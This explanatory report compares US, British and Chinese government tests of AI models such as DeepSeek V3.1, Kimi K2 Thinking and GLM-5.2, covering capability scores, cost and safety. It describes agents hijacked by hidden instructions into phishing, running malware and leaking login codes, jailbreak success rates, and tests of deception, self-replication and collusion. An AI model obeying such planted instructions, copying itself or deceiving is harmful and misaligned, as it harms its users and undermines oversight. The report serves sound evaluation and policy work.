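*DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that the centre ran the published weights itself rather than using DeepSeek's API. DeepSeek therefore could not see the questions, refuse the tests or change the model halfway through. But the results may not apply to DeepSeek's own app, because a company can add filters on its servers.

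Without the developer's help, testers may also choose the wrong settings and underrate a model. In its later reports, CAISI checked for this by repeating the developer's published tests and comparing the scores.

### Performance and cost

The best US model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark. CAISI later used the same methods to evaluate Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, and the table gives some of the scores from that evaluation in per cent.

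| Benchmark | Best US model | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (cyber) | 66.7 (Opus 4) | 42.2 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
| Cybench (cyber) | 73.5 (GPT-5) | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 66.7 (Opus 4) | 42.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 90.2 (Opus 4) | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| MMMLU (knowledge in several languages) | 87.7 (GPT-5) | 77.7 | 82.2 | 83.2 |
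| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 86.9 (GPT-5) | 71.2 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 (GPT-5) | 82.3 | 86.2 | 93.1 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 (GPT-5) | 72.9 | 77.6 | 84.3 |

V3.1 was furthest behind in cyber. GPT-5 led it by 33.5 percentage points on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles that the US institute also used in 2024. That gap is far too large to be chance. On the SMT mathematics test, GPT-5 led by 5.6 points, or about three problems out of 58, which could easily be luck.

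However, DeepSeek's models were improving quickly. R1 had solved 16.7 per cent of the Cybench tasks and 25.4 per cent of the software tasks, and V3.1 more than doubled both scores.

V3.1 also beat gpt-oss on six of the eight benchmarks, losing only on the two cyber tests. Much of the American lead in this table therefore comes from closed models. GPT-5 and Opus 4 were not available to people who wanted to run a model on their own computers, and for tasks other than cyber, those people would often have done better with DeepSeek than with gpt-oss.

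CAISI found that one US model performed about as well as V3.1 across the 13 performance benchmarks and was 35 per cent cheaper on average. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies it as GPT-5-mini. CAISI compared the cost of doing the tasks, which depends on both the price per token (the small pieces of text by which companies charge) and the number of tokens a model uses. A model with half the price per token costs 50 per cent more to use if it needs three times as many tokens.

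### Hijacking, jailbreaks and political narratives

CAISI tested whether hidden instructions could hijack agents built on each model. Agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents based on US frontier models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details, all in a simulated environment.

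A company needs absolute failure rates, not just a ratio, to judge how often its agent would fail. In one test, Ticong reports, DeepSeek R1 tried to give away two-factor login codes in 37 per cent of attempts, against 4 per cent for US models. Even a 4 per cent failure rate is alarming if an agent reads thousands of emails a day, so a company would need other protections with any of these models.

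CAISI also sent the models openly malicious requests, using a common jailbreak. R1-0528 responded to 94 per cent of them, while the US reference models responded to 8 per cent.

For an open-weight model, the hijacking result is probably more useful than the jailbreak result. Hijacking harms the agent's own user, who has no reason to weaken the model's resistance to it. Someone with harmful intentions can remove the refusals from a downloaded copy, however well the original resists jailbreaks. The 94 per cent jailbreak figure therefore matters mainly for people who lack the skill or patience to do that, and for companies that want to offer the model to the public.

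The political test measured how often models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that the test used 190 open-ended questions. DeepSeek models repeated four times as many of these narratives as the US models, though the rates were low. According to Ticong, V3.1 repeated them in 5 per cent of its English answers and 12 per cent of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the US models. CAISI ran the weights itself, so these tendencies must come from the model and not from a filter on DeepSeek's servers.

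The centre worried about this partly because the models were so widely used. Downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000 per cent since January 2025.

### Objections to the DeepSeek report

Eric Hartford, a developer of uncensored open models, called the report a political hit piece. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he objected that CAISI had not included open models such as Llama and Mistral for comparison, which might have shown that weak safeguards are common to open models and not peculiar to Chinese ones. He also wanted a comparison with early US models.

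CAISI compared the Chinese models with their current rivals, which is the comparison people choosing a model in 2025 needed. But only one of the US models, gpt-oss, was open-weight, and that is too few to separate the effect of openness from that of nationality. NIST's summary makes the two harder to separate by giving a single jailbreak figure for the US models combined.

The choice of attacks raises a similar problem, because CAISI's January 2025 work with British testers had already shown that resistance to known attacks does little to predict resistance to new ones. Still, inexperienced attackers are likely to start with known attacks, so a model that fails against them is a poor choice however well its rivals might resist new ones.

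CAISI later strengthened its hijacking tests. When it evaluated Z.ai's GLM-5.2, it tried 31 public attacks and used a separate set of tasks to pick the one that worked best against each model it tested. It also had an automated system develop new attacks for each model.

Hartford's complaint about private benchmarks is harder to settle. As in the 2024 tests, private tasks guard against training on the answers, but outsiders can't check the results, and CAISI has an obvious national interest in the results. The choice of benchmarks mattered in the 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. The model looked about as good as US models released two months earlier on the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, but on CAISI's suite, which includes private tests, it matched one released eight months earlier. The gap doesn't prove that DeepSeek trained on the public tests, because companies also tend to report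 benchmarks that suit their models. CAISI said it had committed to its suite in advance, which would rule out picking tests by their results, but outsiders can't verify this.

Hartford wrote that DeepSeek allegedly cost more per token and that CAISI gave no methodology, but CAISI's claim was about the cost of completing tasks. A fairer objection is that CAISI's headline cost claim depended on a single US model. The comparison may also mean little to people who run DeepSeek on their own machines, because they don't pay a developer's price per token.

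CAISI's later results are the best evidence that its cost method was not designed to favour US companies. According to CAISI (2026), V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, and the difference across all seven ranged from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive. CAISI chose GPT-5.4 mini because it was the only US model left after excluding those that performed significantly worse or cost significantly more per token. It then compared costs only on tasks that both models solved.

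Hartford also objected that CAISI tested for Chinese bias but not for American bias. CAISI had instructions to look for foreign influence, and it asked the US models the same questions as DeepSeek. This comparison supports the narrow finding that DeepSeek repeats Chinese government narratives more often, but it doesn't show that the US models are politically neutral, because CAISI didn't ask questions designed to reveal US government narratives.

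Finally, Hartford accused NIST of blurring the difference between sending data to DeepSeek's servers in China and running the weights locally. CAISI tested local copies, and Hartford is right that the tests produced no evidence of spyware or backdoors. But such tests can't rule out a hidden behaviour that appears only in rare conditions. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) also warned that ordinary evaluations may miss some differences in how Chinese models behave. A buyer who relies on the results should still limit what an agent can reach on the company's network.

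### Whether one report can serve safety and trade

The critics' best evidence is a statement by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in NIST's own announcement. He said the report made clear that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The second remark goes well beyond the tests, because CAISI had measured three models from one Chinese company and no French or Canadian ones.

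A government can have a commercial reason to publish a true result. DeepSeek's agents were easy to hijack, even if that finding also helped OpenAI sell its products. The commercial interest matters only if it affected the tests or the choice of which results to publish.

CAISI's later reports give reason to trust its tests, because they include findings that favour Chinese companies, such as V4 Pro's lower cost and GLM-5.2's good resistance to hijacking. UK AISI has also reached similar results on cyber, with both institutes finding GLM-5.2 comparable to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The two institutes' findings are not fully independent, because CAISI uses UK AISI's Inspect software and they work closely together, but Britain has less to gain from making US companies look good.

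CAISI's choice of what to publish is more worrying. Most of its reports on named models concern Chinese ones, so readers can learn a Chinese model's weaknesses in detail but often see US models only as points of comparison. CAISI could reduce this bias by publishing the same security scores for major US models when they go on sale.

The political framing also affects who will act on the findings. A US bank choosing a model may not care about Lutnick's remarks, but a Chinese developer, or an official in a country that buys from both the US and China, has more reason to dismiss the whole report as advertising.

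American policy proposals openly combine security with commercial competition. The House Committee on Homeland Security recommended sharing information on threats and building an American alternative to Chinese open models. It acknowledged that the United States lacked an open-weight competitor at the price and performance buyers wanted. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (Remler, 2026) argued against banning advanced Chinese models and against ignoring their risks. The committee's and Remler's proposals both need tests that buyers trust, so exaggerating the results would hurt even officials who mainly want American companies to win.

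### Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2

Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025, and CAISI published its evaluation of the model on 12 December. CAISI considered Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but only a modest improvement on V3.1. In the table above, Kimi K2 Thinking slightly beat GPT-5 on one mathematics test but trailed it by more than 30 points on Cybench.

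CAISI measured the average share of Chinese Communist Party talking points that a model agreed with, and the results depended heavily on the language. For Kimi K2 Thinking, the share was about 26 per cent in Chinese but 7 per cent in English, and it was also low in Spanish and Arabic. The scores aren't comparable with those in the DeepSeek report because CAISI had since added questions.

In the month after its release, users downloaded the model from the sharing platform Hugging Face a tenth as often as R1 and less than a twentieth as often as gpt-oss over the same period. A dangerous flaw in it would therefore have affected fewer people, at least at first.

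CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. V4 Pro was the strongest Chinese model CAISI had tested by then, but its results were uneven. It solved 96 to 97 per cent of the problems on three mathematics benchmarks, close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, it scored 44 per cent against GPT-5.5's 78. It solved 46 per cent of abstract reasoning puzzles, compared with 79 per cent for GPT-5.5.

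Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes it as probably the most capable open-weight model at that time. The assessment also gives an unusually full account of testing a model without the developer's help. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on rented cloud servers. It used a compressed version because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to customers. To check the setup, it reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks. It also used a prompt that Z.ai had published for mathematics, because scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it.

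| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Best US model tested |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (writing attacks for known browser flaws) | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 57.2 ± 1.1 (Mythos Preview) |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 70.5 ± 2.7 (GPT-5.5) |
| PortBench (software) | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 80.1 ± 2.5 (Mythos Preview) |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 89.6 ± 1.4 (Mythos Preview) |
| FrontierScience (science) | 74.5 ± 3.1 | 83.0 ± 2.7 (Mythos Preview) |
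| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 97.8 ± 1.0 | 98.7 ± 0.7 (GPT-5.5) |

Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. The models all scored close to 100 per cent in mathematics, so those scores can't be used to rank them.

For these capability results, CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with US models whose system-level safeguards, such as separate filters, were off, which required the US developers' cooperation. For the safeguard tests, it used the public versions of the US models and ran the Chinese models without extra filters, as a company hosting them itself might. That comparison is realistic for such a company, although the company could add its own filters.

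GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI used a public jailbreak. But it never refused the ten tasks that involved writing attacks on software and stated no malicious purpose. It answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the US models did, though fewer than other Chinese models did.

None of the public hijacking attacks worked against GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. It also resisted attacks that CAISI's automated system developed for it longer than other open-weight models did, but not as long as closed US models. Chinese and open-weight models therefore need not share the weakness CAISI found in DeepSeek.

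### How testers turn scores into months

CAISI takes several steps to estimate that one model is eight months behind another. It begins by running many models on the same tasks. It then uses a method inspired by item response theory, which examiners developed to estimate both students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions from students' answers.

In CAISI's version, each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

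p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

A model whose ability (θ) equals a task's difficulty (δ) has a 50 per cent chance of solving it. The estimates of θ and δ are the values that best fit all the recorded successes and failures. To evaluate V4 Pro, CAISI used results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It gave each of five fields equal weight, because otherwise a field with thousands of questions would dominate one with 50.

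CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds (10^(460/400) ≈ 14). If V4 Pro has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 per cent of the time.

The last step is to find an older US model with about the same ability. V4 Pro was closest to GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier, so CAISI estimated a lag of eight months. It also drew trend lines through each country's successive top models, and these too were roughly eight months apart.

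The answer depends heavily on which tests are used. The method is based on the assumption that a single number can describe a model's ability, but V4 Pro was nearly level with the US frontier in mathematics and far behind in cyber tasks. An average across fields is useful for judging overall ability but poor for judging any particular danger.

The difference in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. If US models improve twice as fast this year as last year, a Chinese model that is still eight months behind trails by twice as much. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* interpreted CAISI's V4 Pro results as a widening gap, although CAISI described the US lead as roughly eight months.

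CAISI later estimated a shorter lag for GLM-5.2, about six months, by matching its overall ability to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. In cyber, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, from February 2026, a lag of about four months. But CAISI had changed its tests since testing V4 Pro. The benchmarks it listed for GLM-5.2 did not include abstract reasoning, one of V4 Pro's weak areas, which may explain some of the fall from eight months to six.

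### The British estimate

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the summer of 2026, was the institute's first public analysis of the gap between open and closed models. It covered only hacking and compared models regardless of their country of origin. Both of the open models it reported on, GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, were Chinese.

The institute used 70 tasks that test separate cyber skills, with five attempts at each. Eighteen tasks were at the technical non-expert level and 8 were at expert level, which usually requires more than ten years' experience. The institute also ran the models on simulated networks, including The Last Ones, which involves a 32-step attack and which it had used to test Mythos Preview.

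| Model | Tester and test | Similar to | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, all fields | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, separate cyber skills | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, all fields | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
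| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, separate cyber skills | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, simulated networks | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

UK AISI's range of four to seven months comes from GLM-5.2's results on the two kinds of test. The earlier range of six to ten months covers open models released between January and September 2025. The institute did not publish those earlier tests in detail, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change comes from better Chinese models and how much from the timing of model releases. In 2025 the institute cited outside data that put the general gap at four to eight months. Figueiredo (2026), in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*, reported that Andrew Strait, a senior official at the institute, had put it at five to seven months.

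V4 Pro did worse on the simulated networks than its five-month lag on tests of individual skills would suggest. On The Last Ones, one of these networks, it did not get as far as Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and had not been at the cyber frontier. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. The institute couldn't tell whether the models lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long task. It considered the network results weaker evidence because there were fewer of them.

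The open models were cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a full run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5, which might partly make up for V4 Pro being less capable. UK AISI thought it had slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get their best performance. The open models' safeguards hardly interfered with the tests.

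UK AISI treats the four to seven months by which open models lag as time for defenders to prepare. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which brought a large jump in hacking ability, appeared in April 2026. If that lag held, open models would match the jump between August and November. UK AISI warned that this could not be predicted from its results, because the open models it tested had only caught up with US models from before the jump.

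Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench in tests by UK AISI and CAISI, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. Before Kimi K3, only four publicly released models had completed The Last Ones, all of them closed. The overall cyber estimate for Kimi K3 is less certain than those for other models because it is based only on ExploitBench.

The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argued that governments should judge Chinese models by what they can do and not only by how far they trail American models. The argument holds for a hospital with an outdated network, because a model that can break into that network is dangerous to the hospital even if a better American model exists.

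### What a test after release cannot do

Testers who rely on published weights get a model at the same time as the public. CAISI published its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking 36 days after the model's release. It finished testing GLM-5.2 in about three weeks and published the results on 17 July, a month after release (CAISI, 2026). Companies can also replace a model before its test results are published. Morales pointed out in *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* that DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp in the same week as CAISI's report on its older models.

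CNAS recommended that the Commerce Department publish risk assessments of Chinese models within 72 hours of release. That would help people who have not yet adopted a model, but even the light tier of testing that UK AISI piloted in 2024 took longer than three days. The department would have to rely on automated tests and correct its findings later.

Kimi K3 is a partial exception, because UK AISI and CAISI published their limited assessment four days before the weights were due. If other Chinese developers also offer a model before publishing its weights, defenders could get some notice without any agreement between governments. But the developer chooses whether to wait, and a few days are not enough to fix much software.

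Testers can't get a flaw fixed in copies that people have already downloaded. DeepSeek could train its next model to resist the attacks that worked on R1-0528, or add filters to its own service. Other organisations can publish a safer version, as Huawei and Zhejiang University did with DeepSeek-R1-Safe. But users have to find out about the new version and choose to install it, and anyone who wants the weaker safeguards can keep the old one. The House committee found that much of the use of Chinese open models in the US economy is hard to track, so a government couldn't identify every user to warn them.

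Testers also cannot learn about models that a Chinese company has not released. The company may have a stronger model in its laboratory, or may use one internally for months before publishing it. CAISI's estimates compare only public models, and US companies also keep their strongest systems private, so the estimates could overstate or understate the real gap. If a Chinese company withheld the weights of its best model, CAISI and UK AISI could test that model only as customers.

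## Chinese institutes' tests of US models

Most of the strongest US models are closed, so Chinese testers can rarely download the weights, as CAISI did with DeepSeek. They have to access GPT, Claude and Gemini models through the developers' servers, but Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a private group, have both published tests of all three families.

### The testing bodies and their ties to the state

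China's official counterpart to UK AISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) described it as the government's apparent response to the foreign institutes, whose international network had left China out. Unlike UK AISI and CAISI, CnAISDA is a coalition of existing institutions with Tsinghua University as its hub, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. Most of its members appear in IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a survey of government-linked bodies that do similar work to the British and US institutes.

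The association's standing is uncertain. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, called its emergence pivotal but noted substantial domestic challenges. Geopolitechs, in *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, expected a new China-backed world AI organisation to replace the association as the country's main body for AI safety work abroad.

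Shanghai AI Laboratory (Shanghai AI Lab), a member of the association, is a state-backed research laboratory. Unlike UK AISI and CAISI, it also builds its own models. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, February 2026) introduced the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance's own benchmark of frontier risks.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, has run a safety benchmark with an industry alliance since April 2024. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the Chinese state sometimes uses that alliance to choose which companies get subsidies, so companies may feel some pressure to take part.

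CAICT's July 2025 round covered 15 models, all from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai). CAICT rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable", according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. It anonymised most of the results in its later research report. For 2026, it invited Chinese companies to register their models for tests in June and July and promised them certificates. These rounds are a service to Chinese industry and provide little information about US models.

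Concordia AI describes itself as an independent social enterprise and is not a government body. It works closely with some of the organisations it writes about. It wrote a risk framework with Shanghai AI Lab and another with Z.ai.

### Shanghai AI Lab's first report

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers 18 models available by 10 July 2025. Nine came from US companies. Four were Meta's open-weight Llama models, and the other five were closed: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and o4-mini. The laboratory ran most of the open models on its own machines and reached the closed ones only through their developers' official APIs. It therefore tested the US closed models as a customer would, with the public safeguards on.

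The tests covered seven risks:

- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical weapons
- persuasion and manipulation
- strategic deception
- AI research that escapes human control
- self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other machines
- collusion between agents

For most of these, the laboratory sorted models into three zones. Green models are suitable for routine release with monitoring, yellow models need stronger protections and controlled release, and red models should not be developed or released further until their developers have reduced the risk.

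No model reached the red zone. All were green for cyberattacks and uncontrolled AI research. Most were green for deception and self-replication, though several reasoning models (which work through a problem before answering) were yellow. Most models were yellow for persuasion. For biology and chemistry, the laboratory could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone.

The cyber verdict is based partly on Cybench's 40 hacking puzzles. DeepSeek R1-0528 solved 25 per cent of them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Sonnet and o4-mini each solved 22.5 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Flash 20 per cent and GPT-4o 17.5 per cent. DeepSeek solved only one more puzzle than the best US models, which doesn't show that it was better at hacking. Most of the puzzles that models solved had taken the first human team to solve them less than 11 minutes, although one had taken 132 minutes.

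The laboratory concluded that making models more capable also makes them less safe. But its "safety score" for these puzzles is 1 minus the Cybench score, so a model that solves more of them gets a lower safety score by definition. The puzzles also can't show whether a developer has added safeguards that keep a skilled model from helping criminals.

### The 2026 version

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, for version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. They updated the assessments of five of the seven risks, leaving out collusion and biological and chemical weapons.

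The cyber test, PACEbench, is more realistic than the puzzles. It has 32 simulated environments of four kinds. In 17, the agent attacks one machine with one known flaw. Seven contain several machines, usually with harmless ones mixed in, so the agent must first find a target. In five, the agent must break into one machine to reach the next, and in three, a commercial-grade firewall protects the target. Each model gets five attempts, and the overall score is a weighted average from 0 to 1.

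| Model | One machine | Several machines | Chained | Defended | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.590 | 0.370 | 0.133 | 0.333 | 0.335 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.410 | 0.370 | 0.067 | 0.333 | 0.280 |
| Qwen3-max (Alibaba) | 0.350 | 0.260 | 0.133 | 0.000 | 0.190 |
| GLM-4.7 (Z.ai) | 0.410 | 0.210 | 0.067 | 0.000 | 0.166 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.470 | 0.160 | 0.067 | 0.000 | 0.161 |
| Grok 4 | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.012 |

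The report contradicts itself on the defended targets. Its text says no model got past a firewall, but its scores include one success each for Claude, GPT-5.2 and the Chinese model MiniMax-M2.1. If the text is right, Claude's overall score would fall to about 0.27 and GPT-5.2's to about 0.21. They would still be the top two, but GPT-5.2 would be only slightly ahead of Qwen3-max. The text also says a ByteDance model performed worst, with a score of 0.075, although Grok 4 and a Kimi model scored lower.

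Grok 4 solved about one of the 17 simplest tasks, fewer than ByteDance's much smaller open model, which looks odd for a leading model. Refusals or trouble with the testing tools could explain this better than a lack of skill. Tool errors similarly held back o1 in the joint US and British tests of 2024.

No model completed the longest attack chain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro got into the first machine but failed to move on to the next. The Shanghai finding was out of date two months later, when UK AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had finished a 32-step attack.

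Liu and colleagues also tested remedies, including a training method that reduced models' opinion shifts under persuasion by up to 62 per cent without making them less capable. In another experiment, flawed examples making up only 1 to 5 per cent of the training data were enough to make a model dishonest in unrelated areas. These results could help developers in any country.

### Concordia AI's monitoring

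Concordia AI runs a monitoring platform that compares models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. It covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control. Each model gets a capability score and a safety score, and a risk index for each area.

The first edition, for the third quarter of 2025, reported record risk levels in all four areas. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* states that the highest risk index rose over a year by 31 per cent for cyberattacks, 38 per cent for biology, 17 per cent for chemistry and 50 per cent for loss of control. The GPT and Claude families had consistently low risk. Loss-of-control risk rose sharply for xAI's Grok, as did biology risk for Tencent's Hunyuan. For DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models, risk in the misuse areas peaked early and then fell.

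The report for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. Concordia AI launched a second version of the platform on 19 July 2026. By August it was reporting that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold, according to its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*.

Concordia's results support part of CAISI's criticism of DeepSeek. CAISI had found US models much more resistant to a common jailbreak, and when Concordia tried 31 jailbreak methods, only the Claude and GPT families consistently scored above 80 out of 100. Concordia is a Chinese group with no obvious reason to favor American companies. But Grok's record shows that US models are not always low-risk. Concordia also found open and closed models about equally safe except in biology, which counts against Hartford's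 suggestion that DeepSeek's weaknesses were typical of open models.

### The same tests with different results

Chinese, British and US testers use many of the same tools. Shanghai AI Lab, like CAISI, ran its hacking puzzles and other agent tests on UK AISI's Inspect software. All the testers in the table below used Cybench, but the scores they reported differ widely.

| Tester | Model | Score (per cent) | Known conditions |
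|---|---|---|---|
| US institute, 2024 | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.5 | Average of ten attempts, 100 messages each |
| Shanghai AI Lab, 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22.5 | One run, 30 messages, up to three answers |
| Shanghai AI Lab, 2025 | DeepSeek R1-0528 | 25.0 | One run, 30 messages, up to three answers |
| Concordia AI, late 2025 | Best model tested | 40.0 | Not stated in its summary |
| CAISI, 2025 | DeepSeek V3.1 | 40.0 | CAISI ran the weights itself |
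| CAISI, 2025 | GPT-5 | 73.5 | Closed model |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly worse in Shanghai than an older model, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had done in the US test. The difference could be chance, but one would expect the newer model to be clearly ahead. The message limit is a likely reason, because Shanghai AI Lab recorded a failure when a model ran out of turns, and even strong models such as o4-mini did. Refusals may also have lowered the scores, since the laboratory had no helpful-only versions.

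The gap between Concordia's and CAISI's Cybench scores is harder to explain. Concordia's first edition included GPT-5, at least in its biology tests, but its best Cybench score was far below CAISI's score for GPT-5. If Concordia ran GPT-5 on Cybench, its set-up brought out only about half of what the model could do.

The biology results have a similar problem. In the 2024 US test, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet slightly beat human experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. A year later, Concordia reported that GPT-5 scored 71.5 on questions from the same collection, below the experts' 79. The US testers had given Claude specialised biology software. If Concordia did not give its test subjects such software, the two results are compatible, but a government that read only one would be misled about how models compare with experts.

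The two institutes tested different parts of self-replication. The AI Security Institute split it into stages and found in 2025 that the best models were good at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and keep their access. Shanghai AI Lab tested whether an agent could install a working copy of itself on another machine. A yellow rating from Shanghai AI Lab therefore concerns the stage that the AI Security Institute found hardest for models. The two institutes would need to exchange their tasks to find out whether they disagree.

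The thresholds differ as well. Shanghai AI Lab put most models in the yellow zone for persuasion, whereas the Frontier Model Forum's definition of the main frontier risks focuses on weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy. A Chinese tester could ask for controls on a US model that its developer considers unremarkable. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Concordia wrote with Z.ai, also argues for more cautious triggers before an open-weight release, partly because the developer cannot monitor how people use the model.

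Agreement on cyber tests would be the most useful for later cooperation, because testers in all three countries already use the same puzzles and software, and a warning about a hacking model needs a quick response. They could begin by testing an open-weight model that each can download, using the same number of attempts and messages, and comparing scores. Until their scores match, Beijing would have little reason to trust an American warning, and Washington would have little reason to trust a Chinese all-clear.

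Some of the Chinese bodies want more comparable tests. The Beijing institute and the World Internet Conference wrote most of the conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), with contributions from CAICT and foreign experts. It recommends coordinating evaluations across countries so that others can compare and review the evidence, and testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment where the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse.

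### What US restrictions leave for Chinese testers

US developers try to keep their closed models out of China. OpenAI began blocking API traffic from China in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies more than 50 per cent owned by firms from unsupported countries such as China, wherever those companies operate.

Chinese institutes have still tested released US models despite these restrictions. Shanghai AI Lab's February 2026 report includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released after tightening its rules. But a developer can close an account at any time, and a tester who depends on ordinary access can't ask for helpful-only versions or visible monitor reasoning. Chinese institutes can't access the most sensitive US models even after release. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, for example, a Chinese institute could at most have tested its public version, Fable 5.1.

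It is unclear whether a Chinese body has ever tested an unreleased US model, since a confidential test might leave no public record. Shanghai AI Lab's 2025 tests used only models that were already available.

It is also unclear whether a foreign institute has tested an unreleased Chinese model. The closest known case is the US and British assessment of Kimi K3 before its weights were due to be released. Concordia AI reported in September 2026 that Z.ai was releasing GLM-5.3 in stages, which might give foreign testers a similar period for testing.

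### China's own requirements before release

Chinese law, unlike British law, requires checks before some AI services go public. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023, require a company to complete a security assessment and file with the authorities if its service could influence public opinion. The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China. Models that a company uses for research or internally are exempt as long as it doesn't offer them to the public in China.

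Under a technical standard from February 2024, companies need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, including political content, discrimination and breaches of privacy. At least 90 per cent of the answers in a sample of 1,000 must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a sample it should answer.

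A model could pass all of this and still be very good at breaking into networks, because the standard mainly covers what a model says to the public. Zhang Linghan, a Chinese law professor, said in an interview summarised by ChinAI that China's frontier rules do not require regular red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a model, and depend mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and prompt reports to the government. According to Geopolitechs, the regulator has handled newer risks through annual updates to a governance framework from the standards committee TC260 instead of quickly issuing new binding laws.

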